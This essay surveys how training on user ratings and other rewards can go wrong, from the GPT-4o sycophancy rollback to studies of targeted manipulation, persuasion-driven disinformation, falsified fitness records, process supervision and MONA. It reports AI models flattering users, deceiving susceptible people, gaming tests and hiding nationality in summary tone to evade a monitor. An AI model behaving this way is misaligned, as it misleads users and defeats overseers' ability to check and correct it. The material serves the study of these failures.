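OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the service. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

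OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data.

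Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.10 points above a flattering one, and three changes each raise the flattering answer's relative score by 0.04. The honest answer still scores higher with any one change, but with all three the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher, and training starts to favour it.

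OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which compares how different groups of users respond to the old and new versions, and users seemed to like the new one. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the test results over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

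The A/B test offered little protection because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well on them whether or not its answers are better. The expert testers were the only safeguard that didn't depend on users' approval or on tests written in advance.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not commit in either account to stop training on thumbs ratings, and it did not report retraining the model without them, so it is unknown how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

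### Why flattery scores well

Experiments with real people suggest that such ratings do reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system and then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

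Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that people may dislike disagreement more than they want extra praise. They gave one model different instructions and measured how often it answered factual questions accurately when a user kept pushing a different answer. It scored 81.9% when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree almost no matter what. Other people then discussed politics with these versions or used them to improve their emails. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but rated the most agreeable version no higher than the one with no special instructions. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly. A developer who trained on these ratings would have a reason to make the accurate version more agreeable, but no clear reason to make it as agreeable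 as the most extreme version.

### Singling out susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from language models simulating users. In each round, the model learned from the highest- and lowest-rated conversations. It behaved well almost everywhere at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings tested.

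| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not admitting that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a harmful first step, such as smoking | The user takes the step and enjoys it | To leave out the drawbacks |
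| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Most people would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users who rewarded this, while the rest preferred responsible advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and treated everyone else properly.

The reward favors a model that treats susceptible users differently from everyone else. Suppose a reply earns 1 point if it suits the user and 0 if it doesn't, and that responsible advice suits 98% of users while encouragement suits the susceptible 2%. Giving everyone responsible advice earns 0.98 on average, and encouraging everyone earns 0.02. A model can average 1 only if it tells the two groups apart. In the experiment, it could do so from descriptions of the users, which suggested that the susceptible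 ones were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result held even when the descriptions did not include gullibility.

When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because the test questions lacked the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Adding ordinary safety training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy chats, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data.

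Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task, the model being trained stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to discourage users from taking the trip, for example by bringing up the weather. As with the imperfect monitors described earlier, the filter removed the obvious behaviour, but training still rewarded a subtler one.

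Because the ratings were simulated, the results show what training can do if some users reward harm, but not how many real users would. The researchers also chose settings where they expected trouble, and they call the one about harmful first steps unrealistic.

### Competing for customers and voters

A company may have to win over people who are choosing between its message and a competitor's. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The model wrote two versions of each message, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies who each picked their favourite. Training made the model write more like the version most of them picked. In the runs below, the model also learned to predict the 20 people's comments. GPT-4o then checked new messages for harmful content.

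| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | | 7.8% | 5.5% |

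The models were instructed to stay truthful, but one trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The simulated customers compared only the pitches, so a model could benefit from inventing a selling point without being penalized for it.

The clearest harm is in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Other results are less certain. El and Zou's abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales and a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Three rounds of checking found misrepresentation in 1.8%, 2.5% and 2.5% of Llama's pitches before training and in 2.7%, 2.5% and 2.5% afterwards, so the 14% rise depends largely on the low first reading. Llama's social media posts became more accurate while also winning more readers.

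The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with basic facts such as age and income, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose, but disinformation in election messages didn't change on average. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. Training a model to win over an audience can make it less honest, but whether it does, and by how much, depends on the model and on what the audience rewards.

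The gain in persuasion carried over to real people in the one case El and Zou tested. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The test didn't establish whether the false claims caused this preference.

### When the model changes the user

A user's reaction reflects what they noticed and how they felt about it at the time. The model can get better reactions by doing better work, but also by hiding faults or by changing what the user believes and wants. In the experiment on harmful first steps, the model changed what users believed and wanted. It persuaded them to do something they had been unsure about, and they gave it better ratings because they were in a better mood afterwards.

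Real conversations contain signs of the same problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to look for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average.

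Ratings were also above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of the conversation. They were well below average where users had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they often regretted. These are correlations, and only some users leave ratings, but they fit the idea that users give harmful conversations low ratings only once they recognise the harm.

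Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't change the share of disempowering ones much. The reward model was less biased towards such answers than the users' ratings would suggest, but it didn't protect against them.

Measuring satisfaction over a longer period, as OpenAI promised to do, would catch some of these harms. For example, a traveller with a false booking confirmation will find out at the airport. But a user who now believes something false may still think the answer was good, and one who has become dependent on a chatbot will keep using it.

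## Judging an answer after its consequences are known

The traveller with the false booking confirmation could give the chatbot a more useful rating at the airport than the night before, because by then they would know what its answer led to. If developers can measure such consequences, they can base the reward on them directly. They can also show people the consequences before asking for a rating. Either way, people still judge the system, but later and with better information.

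### Rewards from measured consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a book chapter released as a preprint in April 2025, Silver and Sutton argue that AI systems should learn mainly from measured consequences. Silver is known for AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

Silver and Sutton argue that when people rate an answer before anyone has acted on it, they usually limit what a system can discover. An expert who rates a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it can reward only what already looks good to an expert. If the assistant finds a better plan that the expert underrates, training discourages it. They contrast this with AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go from the results of games and found strategies that changed how people play.

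The ceiling that human ratings put on a model's performance is probably higher than claimed, because people can often recognise good work they couldn't have produced. The people who taught a simulated robot to do backflips only had to recognise a backflip. Ratings are more limiting when a good idea looks wrong until somebody tries it.

Silver and Sutton's next premise is that measurements don't have this limit. The reward for a language tutor could come from the student's exam results, and the reward for a system that designs materials could come from a sample's tensile strength. They call such rewards grounded. A person's report of an effect, such as how a cake tasted or how much a headache hurts, can also be grounded, but their opinion of the cake's recipe would not be.

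A grounded reward can still be a bad one. Silver and Sutton list sales and likes among the possible signals, and training on heart reactions taught Meta's chatbot to say goodbye too early. A like is a real consequence of an answer, but it may come long before the consequences that matter to the user.

No single measurement suits every user, so the last part of the proposal lets users choose the goal. A user states the goal in ordinary words, and a neural network turns it into a reward by selecting and combining measurements. For "improve my fitness" it might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user also says from time to time how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts which measurements the network uses. The assistant trains constantly on the measurements, and Silver and Sutton hope that a little human data can guide a lot of this automatic learning.

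### A health assistant

Suppose the network starts with this reward for a user who wants to get fitter:

reward = 0.2 × (fall in resting heart rate, in beats per minute) + (extra hours of sleep per night)

The user takes some pills the assistant suggested, feels groggy all day and complains. The network responds by adding 0.5 for every extra 1,000 steps a day. With invented figures for three strategies, the rewards are:

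| What the assistant does | Fall in heart rate | Extra sleep (hours) | Extra steps | First reward | Reward after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests daily walks | 4 | 0.3 | 4,000 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Suggests sedatives and a drug that slows the heart | 12 | 1.5 | −2,000 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Falsifies the fitness tracker's records | 15 | 1.0 | 6,000 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

The complaint worked as Silver and Sutton intend, since walking now earns more reward than the pills. They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and change them when somebody games them. They argue that the same mechanism could stop a paperclip-making system before it uses up the Earth's resources, because people would show concern and the reward would change.

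Correcting the reward with user feedback doesn't stop an agent from falsifying the records, and even encourages it. A user who sees excellent numbers has little reason to complain, so the network gets no signal that anything is wrong. Silver and Sutton accept that their method can't guarantee perfect alignment.

### Would the assistant care about the user?

Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement learning systems, published a long reply soon after the preprint appeared. He agrees with much of it. He also expects future AI to learn mainly from experience and to need long-term goals to become very capable. But he thinks the proposal would produce a dangerous system, and he objects to each part of it.

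Silver and Sutton say one benefit is that a system could find strategies people wouldn't have thought of or approved. Byrnes thinks this is also the main danger. If people can't understand a long-term plan, they can't tell whether it is safe before the system carries it out.

He doesn't think adjusting the mix of measurements would help either. User feedback might change the weights on 100 measurements, but if a powerful system would do something terrible to maximise any combination of them, it doesn't matter how cleverly the network chooses one. A system rewarded for a user's fitness might force that user to exercise under threat of death. If the designers subtracted points for signs of distress, the system could score higher by stopping people from showing any.

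Byrnes's deeper objection concerns the goals the system would develop. In training, good tracker readings, a healthy user and a satisfied user mostly go together, so the reward can't teach the system which of them to care about. Byrnes expects it to be indifferent to the user. It would learn a great deal about what people want without caring whether they get it, much as a hunter tries to work out what an animal is thinking without wishing it well. On his account, most people care about others because the human brain has built-in social drives, which nobody yet knows how to write into a reward function. Today's language models pick up some kindness from the human text they learn to imitate. A system that got nearly all its behaviour from reinforcement learning would have neither the social drives nor the kindness learned from imitation.

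This doesn't require reward seeking. Byrnes gives the example of an agent that gets a reward whenever someone presses a button on the wall. The agent may come to want the button pressed, and take control of the button, without wanting to break open the wall and short the wire behind it. People can similarly understand exactly how an addictive drug works and still avoid it. So a health assistant might never think about its reward and simply want low heart-rate readings, which would be no better for the user.

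Byrnes also doubts that people could keep correcting the reward. Developers already make such corrections, as Cursor did with its coding model. He expects them to work for a long time, but to stop working once a system can foresee and plan around them, for example by hiding what it intends to do. A long record of successful corrections would then be poor evidence that the next one will work. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), published two months after the preprint, Byrnes still expected AI of this type to be "egregiously misaligned" unless someone makes a conceptual breakthrough.

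### How Silver and Sutton could reply

Silver and Sutton's best reply is probably that people would start adjusting the reward while the system was still too weak to resist. Those adjustments would shape its goals, so by the time it could resist, it might have no reason to. Byrnes's drug example gives this some support, because it shows that an agent can keep values it learned earlier even when a new reward is available. Silver and Sutton add that physical experience takes time, which may slow AI self-improvement. A new medicine, for example, still needs trials however clever its designer is.

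People correct only the faults they notice. In the worked example, training would reinforce falsified records from the start, while the assistant was still weak. Byrnes thinks some combination of reward function and training environment would probably produce a capable system that cares about people. But he says nobody has found such a combination, and he sees no reason to expect the errors in this proposal to cancel out.

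Silver and Sutton could also reply that their system might begin as a language model, and so start with whatever kindness such models get from human text. The chapter mentions building on today's foundations, which leaves room for this.

Silver's own plans now seem to rule that reply out. Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Silver left to found Ineffable Intelligence. Huang and Lin, writing for Sequoia, one of its investors, say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company is building a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, with no pre-training. Byrnes's objection therefore applies more strongly to the company's plan than to the 2025 proposal.

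Neither side has tested its claims on the kind of system they are arguing about. Reward seeking in models such as o3 is consistent with Byrnes's worry, but those models started from human text and were then trained mostly on tasks that could be checked automatically. The closest experiment is much smaller and concerns only when an answer is judged.

### Rating advice in hindsight

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and some consequences are too harmful to let happen. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates them instead.

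They start from the observation that an immediate rating contains a forecast. A shopper who has just been advised to buy a certain television rates the advice partly by how well they expect the television to suit them. The chatbot supplied much of the information behind that expectation, so it can raise its rating by making the shopper too optimistic. In simplified form:

immediate rating = the benefit the person expects, given what they believe after the conversation

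hindsight rating = the benefit of the person's choice, given the outcome the simulator predicts

Training with hindsight then goes as follows:

1. The chatbot advises a user, who may be a real person or a language model playing one.
2. The user decides what to do.
3. A second language model, called the world model, predicts what happens as a result.
4. An evaluator sees the outcome as well as the conversation, and says which of two chatbots gave the better service.
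5. The developers train the chatbot on these preferences in the usual way.

The method depends on keeping the conversation from influencing the predicted outcome. One way is to leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt. If the chatbot falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the claim may change what the shopper buys, but it can't change the simulated television's resolution.

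Liang and colleagues also work out how far ahead the evaluator needs to see. Suppose that each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1, and that the benefit at any step lies between r_min and r_max. If the evaluator sees N steps ahead, the missing future can change the comparison between two chatbots by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and benefits between 0 and 1, this limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A long enough simulation therefore gives nearly the same preferences as seeing the whole future. But the limit covers only the consequences after the simulation stops, and it assumes that the simulated ones are accurate.

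### The shopping task

In the main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. It sees a table with each product's price and eight features, some marked as unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. In some versions the customer also wants the lowest price.

The true benefit is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product fails the requirement. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. In one example, television A costs $1,860 and television C costs $1,438, and both have 8K screens. Television B costs $1,010, but its resolution isn't listed. Buying C scores 1, and buying A scores 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K resolution and was the cheapest choice, and the customer bought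 it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta, on 10,000 comparisons for each task. They used a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, as the customer, the evaluator and the simulator. They call their baseline RLHF, but the preferences in both kinds of training came from AI rather than people.

The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B trained with a reward model. The hindsight was partial, meaning that customers learned only about the product they had bought.

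| When the evaluator judged | Simulator | Average rating (−1 to 1) | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | None | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a simulated outcome | The chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced almost perfect ratings but terrible advice. No outcome scores below −1, so an average score of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the one feature they needed. During training, the ratings rose steadily while the true benefit fell.

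Judging answers in hindsight fixed the worst of this, but the chatbot still helped customers only a little. Their average benefit was 0.18, and they would have scored 0 by buying nothing.

The pattern was the same when the chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses. Training on the shopping task also affected scores on unrelated tests. Llama-3-8B's average score on a set of questions designed to reveal made-up answers was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback.

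### The study with human participants

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots with 200 people recruited online. Both were versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other with partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep the product or return it.

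| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At first, people couldn't tell which chatbot was serving them better, so a company comparing the two on immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. OpenAI had much the same problem with its A/B test before the GPT-4o rollback. Users' first impressions of the hindsight-trained chatbot were related to how well their purchases turned out, but there was no significant relationship for the other chatbot.

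These are large differences, but the study was narrow. Participants were role-playing and spent no money of their own. The chatbots' replies were written in advance and covered only ten shopping scenarios, so the very small p-values probably overstate how certain the result is. The outcomes shown to participants also came from the product table. The study is good evidence that training with hindsight made the chatbot more honest about products, but it can't show how well the method works when the outcome is hard to predict.

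### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulator does limited harm, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the outcome. Their results partly support this. When the chatbot's own, weaker model did the simulating, the true benefit dropped only from 0.18 to 0.12. But the simulator's task was easy, because it had to determine whether a product met a stated requirement, and the experiment included a table of the product's features. It is far harder to predict whether a diet will improve someone's health over ten years.

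A chatbot can also exploit a simulator's mistake that it can't influence. Suppose a purchase is worth 1 if the product works and −1 if it breaks. Product B works 80% of the time and product C 50% of the time, but the simulator predicts that C works 90% of the time.

| Product | Simulated benefit | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 |

Training now favours a chatbot that recommends C. The chatbot can score well without lying, by steering people towards whatever the simulator overrates. More training makes it better at this, as with reward model overoptimisation. Developers could look for the simulator's mistakes by comparing some simulated outcomes with real ones, but they would have to wait for the real ones.

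Omissions from a simulation can matter as much as errors in it. In a failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that A was the only suitable model. The customer bought it, and the racks were adjustable, so an evaluator who saw only that outcome would have found nothing wrong. Showing evaluators the outcome for every product would expose the omission. Liang and colleagues tried this and found that it brought ratings and true benefit closer together. This is possible in a shop with three products, but a person asking for career advice has far more options than anyone could simulate.

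Judging an answer in hindsight also protects people less if the answer has changed them. If a chatbot talks someone into smoking, as in the experiment on harmful first steps, an evaluator who saw only one pleasant evening with a cigarette might still approve of the advice. They probably wouldn't if they saw the next thirty years, but the simulator would have to predict those years accurately.

Silver now seems to trust simulation more than Sutton does. Silver's company plans to train its system inside simulated worlds. In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), he argues that this will make the system safer, because researchers can watch how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones. In Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton argues that the world is far more complex than any simulator.

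Watching an agent in a simulation would reveal some bad behaviour, but it is less useful if the agent can tell that it is in one. Claude models have behaved differently depending on whether they thought a network was real, and Byrnes mainly fears a system that acts kindly only while someone could still correct it.

### Simulated societies

Simulated people can also supply the training signal. Stable Alignment, a method from 2023, puts language models in a small artificial society. One model drafts an answer to a question, such as one about a moral dilemma. Neighbouring models comment on the draft and rate it, and the first model revises its answer. The researchers then train another model on these exchanges to prefer the answers that the simulated peers rated highly.

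This feedback is inexpensive to collect, and the comments carry more information than a single score because they can include what was wrong with an answer and how to improve it. But this simulated society consists only of conversation. In the shopping task, the product table showed whether the television a simulated customer ended up with had the right screen. When simulated neighbours dislike an answer about a moral dilemma, there is no comparable fact to check their reaction against. Their reaction is only AI feedback, and a policy trained on it may learn to please language models.

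The signal also depends on who is in the simulated society. El and Zou got different results when they described their simulated voters by age and income instead of by biography. Someone has to write these characters and decide how many hold each view, which amounts to deciding whose approval the model is trained to get.

Developers can check simulated people against real ones. Liang and colleagues did this for ten of their shopping scenarios, with 30 participants judging each one. Their simulated customer took the same actions as the participants 95% of the time and preferred the same store as the majority in all ten scenarios. Ten scenarios is a small sample, so a simulated customer that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten about once in 20 tries. Most people also agree on which of two shops they prefer once they know what they bought. But people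 often disagree about moral dilemmas however much they know, so a majority vote would be a much weaker test there.

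## Rewarding approved steps instead of results

Hindsight gives evaluators better information, but a good result can still come from a method that nobody understood or would have allowed. Some researchers therefore want to train certain systems only on whether each step looks sensible in advance, not on the results, which is the opposite of Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards.

Outcome feedback scores the final result, while process feedback scores the steps on their own merits. A chess teacher who praises a move because the pupil went on to win is giving outcome feedback, even though the praise is for a single move.

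### Ought's argument

The research organisation Ought (2022) argued for process feedback in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, and Ought wants people to trust AI systems for similar reasons. An AI business adviser trained on outcomes would learn to make whatever trades and hiring decisions had brought the best returns. If it were trained on process, it would learn to suggest decisions that a manager thinks are good after examining them closely with AI tools, before anyone carries them out.

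Ought prefers the second adviser for two reasons. Some results, such as a vaccine's effects over several decades, come too late to train on. AI systems can also game measured results. If compromising a sensor is easier than doing the job, a capable enough system trained on the sensor's readings will eventually compromise the sensor.

The argument depends on people being able to break a long task into short ones that make sense on their own. That is fairly easy for a review of whether iron supplements help. Someone finds the studies, checks whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discards the weak ones and summarises the rest. It is harder for tasks like inventing a drug, where nobody knows in advance which steps will be useful.

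Ought also concedes that tuning a whole system for its final result will almost always do better on any one measure. Researchers in computer vision and language processing began with systems made of separate, understandable parts, then replaced them with systems trained as a whole. DeepSeek-R1's training later followed the same pattern by rewarding outcomes regardless of what the model's reasoning contained.

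### Right answers from wrong steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared process and outcome feedback on grade-school mathematics in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained one version of a 70-billion-parameter model only on its own solutions that reached the right answer. They trained another to imitate solutions written by people, and this imitation counts as process feedback because it covers every step.

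Each version then generated 96 solutions per problem. The team chose one by majority vote or with a reward model trained to predict from a partial solution whether the final answer would be right. People also checked the steps of 200 solutions from each system that had reached the correct answer.

| Training | How the team chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
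|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores | Reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The two kinds of feedback led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but models trained on final answers more often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two. It got 12, which counts as fully correct when only the final answer is graded.

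Outcome feedback took much less labelling work, since it needed only a number for each problem instead of a full solution. The figures for faulty reasoning are uncertain. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if a fault counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. One model also learned by imitation and the other from its own attempts, so the difference between them may not come entirely from the feedback.

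The reward model in the last row of the table was trained only on labels for final answers, yet its predictions matched people's judgements of the steps more often (85%) than they matched those labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this result may not hold outside mathematics. In mathematics a bad step usually spoils the answer, whereas manipulating a user may improve the user's ratings.

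*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports that warning. Models rewarded only for their overall verdict on a piece of work also got better at finding the first wrong step. The gains were smaller for records of AI agents' work than for mathematics, because agents often fail by leaving something out, in which case no visible step is wrong.

### Newer comparisons

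Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found a larger difference on harder problems. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on final answers and another on scores from a reward model, which rated each whole solution from 0 to 10 against a rubric written for that problem. On the 2024 AIME, at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and sound reasoning 26.7% of the time for the first copy and 62.6% of the time for the second.

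The researchers most wanted to remove "miracle steps", in which a muddled solution suddenly jumps to the correct answer. The rubric cut these from 175 to 50. Memorisation is a likely cause of miracle steps. When the model had to answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed solution. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were longer.

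Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, scored the reward model's training examples and judged the final results, so the second copy might have learned only to produce answers that Gemini rates highly. Mang and colleagues had people check a sample of Gemini's verdicts and found good agreement and no bias towards the rubric-trained model.

A cruder process reward did worse on reasoning. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on grade-school problems, rewarding the share of its steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution. It got 63.7% of answers right, compared with 53.8% for a model rewarded for final answers. But its reasoning was valid on only 10 of 45 problems, compared with 18 for the answer-trained model. The paper's abstract reports that step validity improved, but its table contradicts this.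 The sample is small, but the process-trained model also wrote longer, more repetitive solutions, as one might expect when each matching calculation earns credit. A reward that was 90% process and 10% outcome produced valid reasoning on 27 problems.

Rewarding steps helps only if the score reflects whether the steps make sense. These scores usually come from learned models. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that such models, like other reward models, are open to reward hacking. When the result can be checked reliably, rewarding the result may be safer.

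### How MONA works

Even accurate scores for each step don't prevent reward hacking if training also passes later rewards back to earlier steps, because the model can learn steps that look fine but set up a hack. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes training each step without passing back later rewards.

| Method | What training maximises for the action at step t |
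|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … up to the last step |
| MONA | rₜ + Aₜ |

Here rₜ is the immediate reward, and γ again sets the weight given to later rewards. Aₜ is the overseer's approval, a judgement of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can think as far ahead as they like, but must judge the action without seeing its results. The researchers cut each recorded attempt into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and run an ordinary training algorithm.

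Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer checks that the tests are correct but not that they cover enough cases, and the program's reward is the share of tests it passes. With invented figures and γ = 1:

| Tests the model writes | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the program | Ordinary training maximises | MONA maximises at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
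| Thorough | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the next step easier. MONA removes this incentive, even though the overseer can't tell trivial tests from thorough ones. It doesn't specifically reward thorough tests, so the model's existing habits still affect which kind it writes, as do any differences in quality that the overseer can notice.

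### Three test settings

Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments on this task and two others, all designed to encourage hacks that take more than one step. The camera figures below come from data released with the original paper, as reported by Heath (2026) in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*.

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, then code | High measured reward, poor results on hidden tests | Lower measured reward, better results on hidden tests |
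| Loan decisions | Scored above 0.4, the most possible without using nationality | Scored about 0.4 |
| Boxes and a camera | Hacked 91.5% of the time, behaved as intended 7.7% | Hacked 0.0% of the time, behaved as intended 99.9% |

For the coding task, the researchers told Gemini 1.5 Flash that it was a bad programmer, so that training had room to improve it. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, it was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list.

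In the loan task, the model first summarised an application, and a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that used only the finances could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

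The ordinarily trained model beat that limit by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same income and expenses more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply, while MONA's barely changed. The monitor almost never caught either model. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid it, so the monitor's penalty did not teach it to do this. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to discuss nationality openly.

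In the third task, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole on a small grid, where a camera would detect the box and end the attempt. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole for twice the reward. MONA also trained this trick out of an agent that had started out always using it, so it does more than keep a model from discovering hacks.

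These results show that the method can work, but under favourable conditions. The two language-model tasks had only two steps. On the grid, the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already behaved perfectly, which real overseers don't have.

### Hacks that fit in one step

MONA doesn't stop a hack that needs only one step, such as hard-coding the expected test results in the coding task. A model could also flatter the overseer into approving a bad action. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as people can judge accurately, as long as no single step could do unacceptable damage. For a very capable system, those steps might have to be short, which would require many more approvals.

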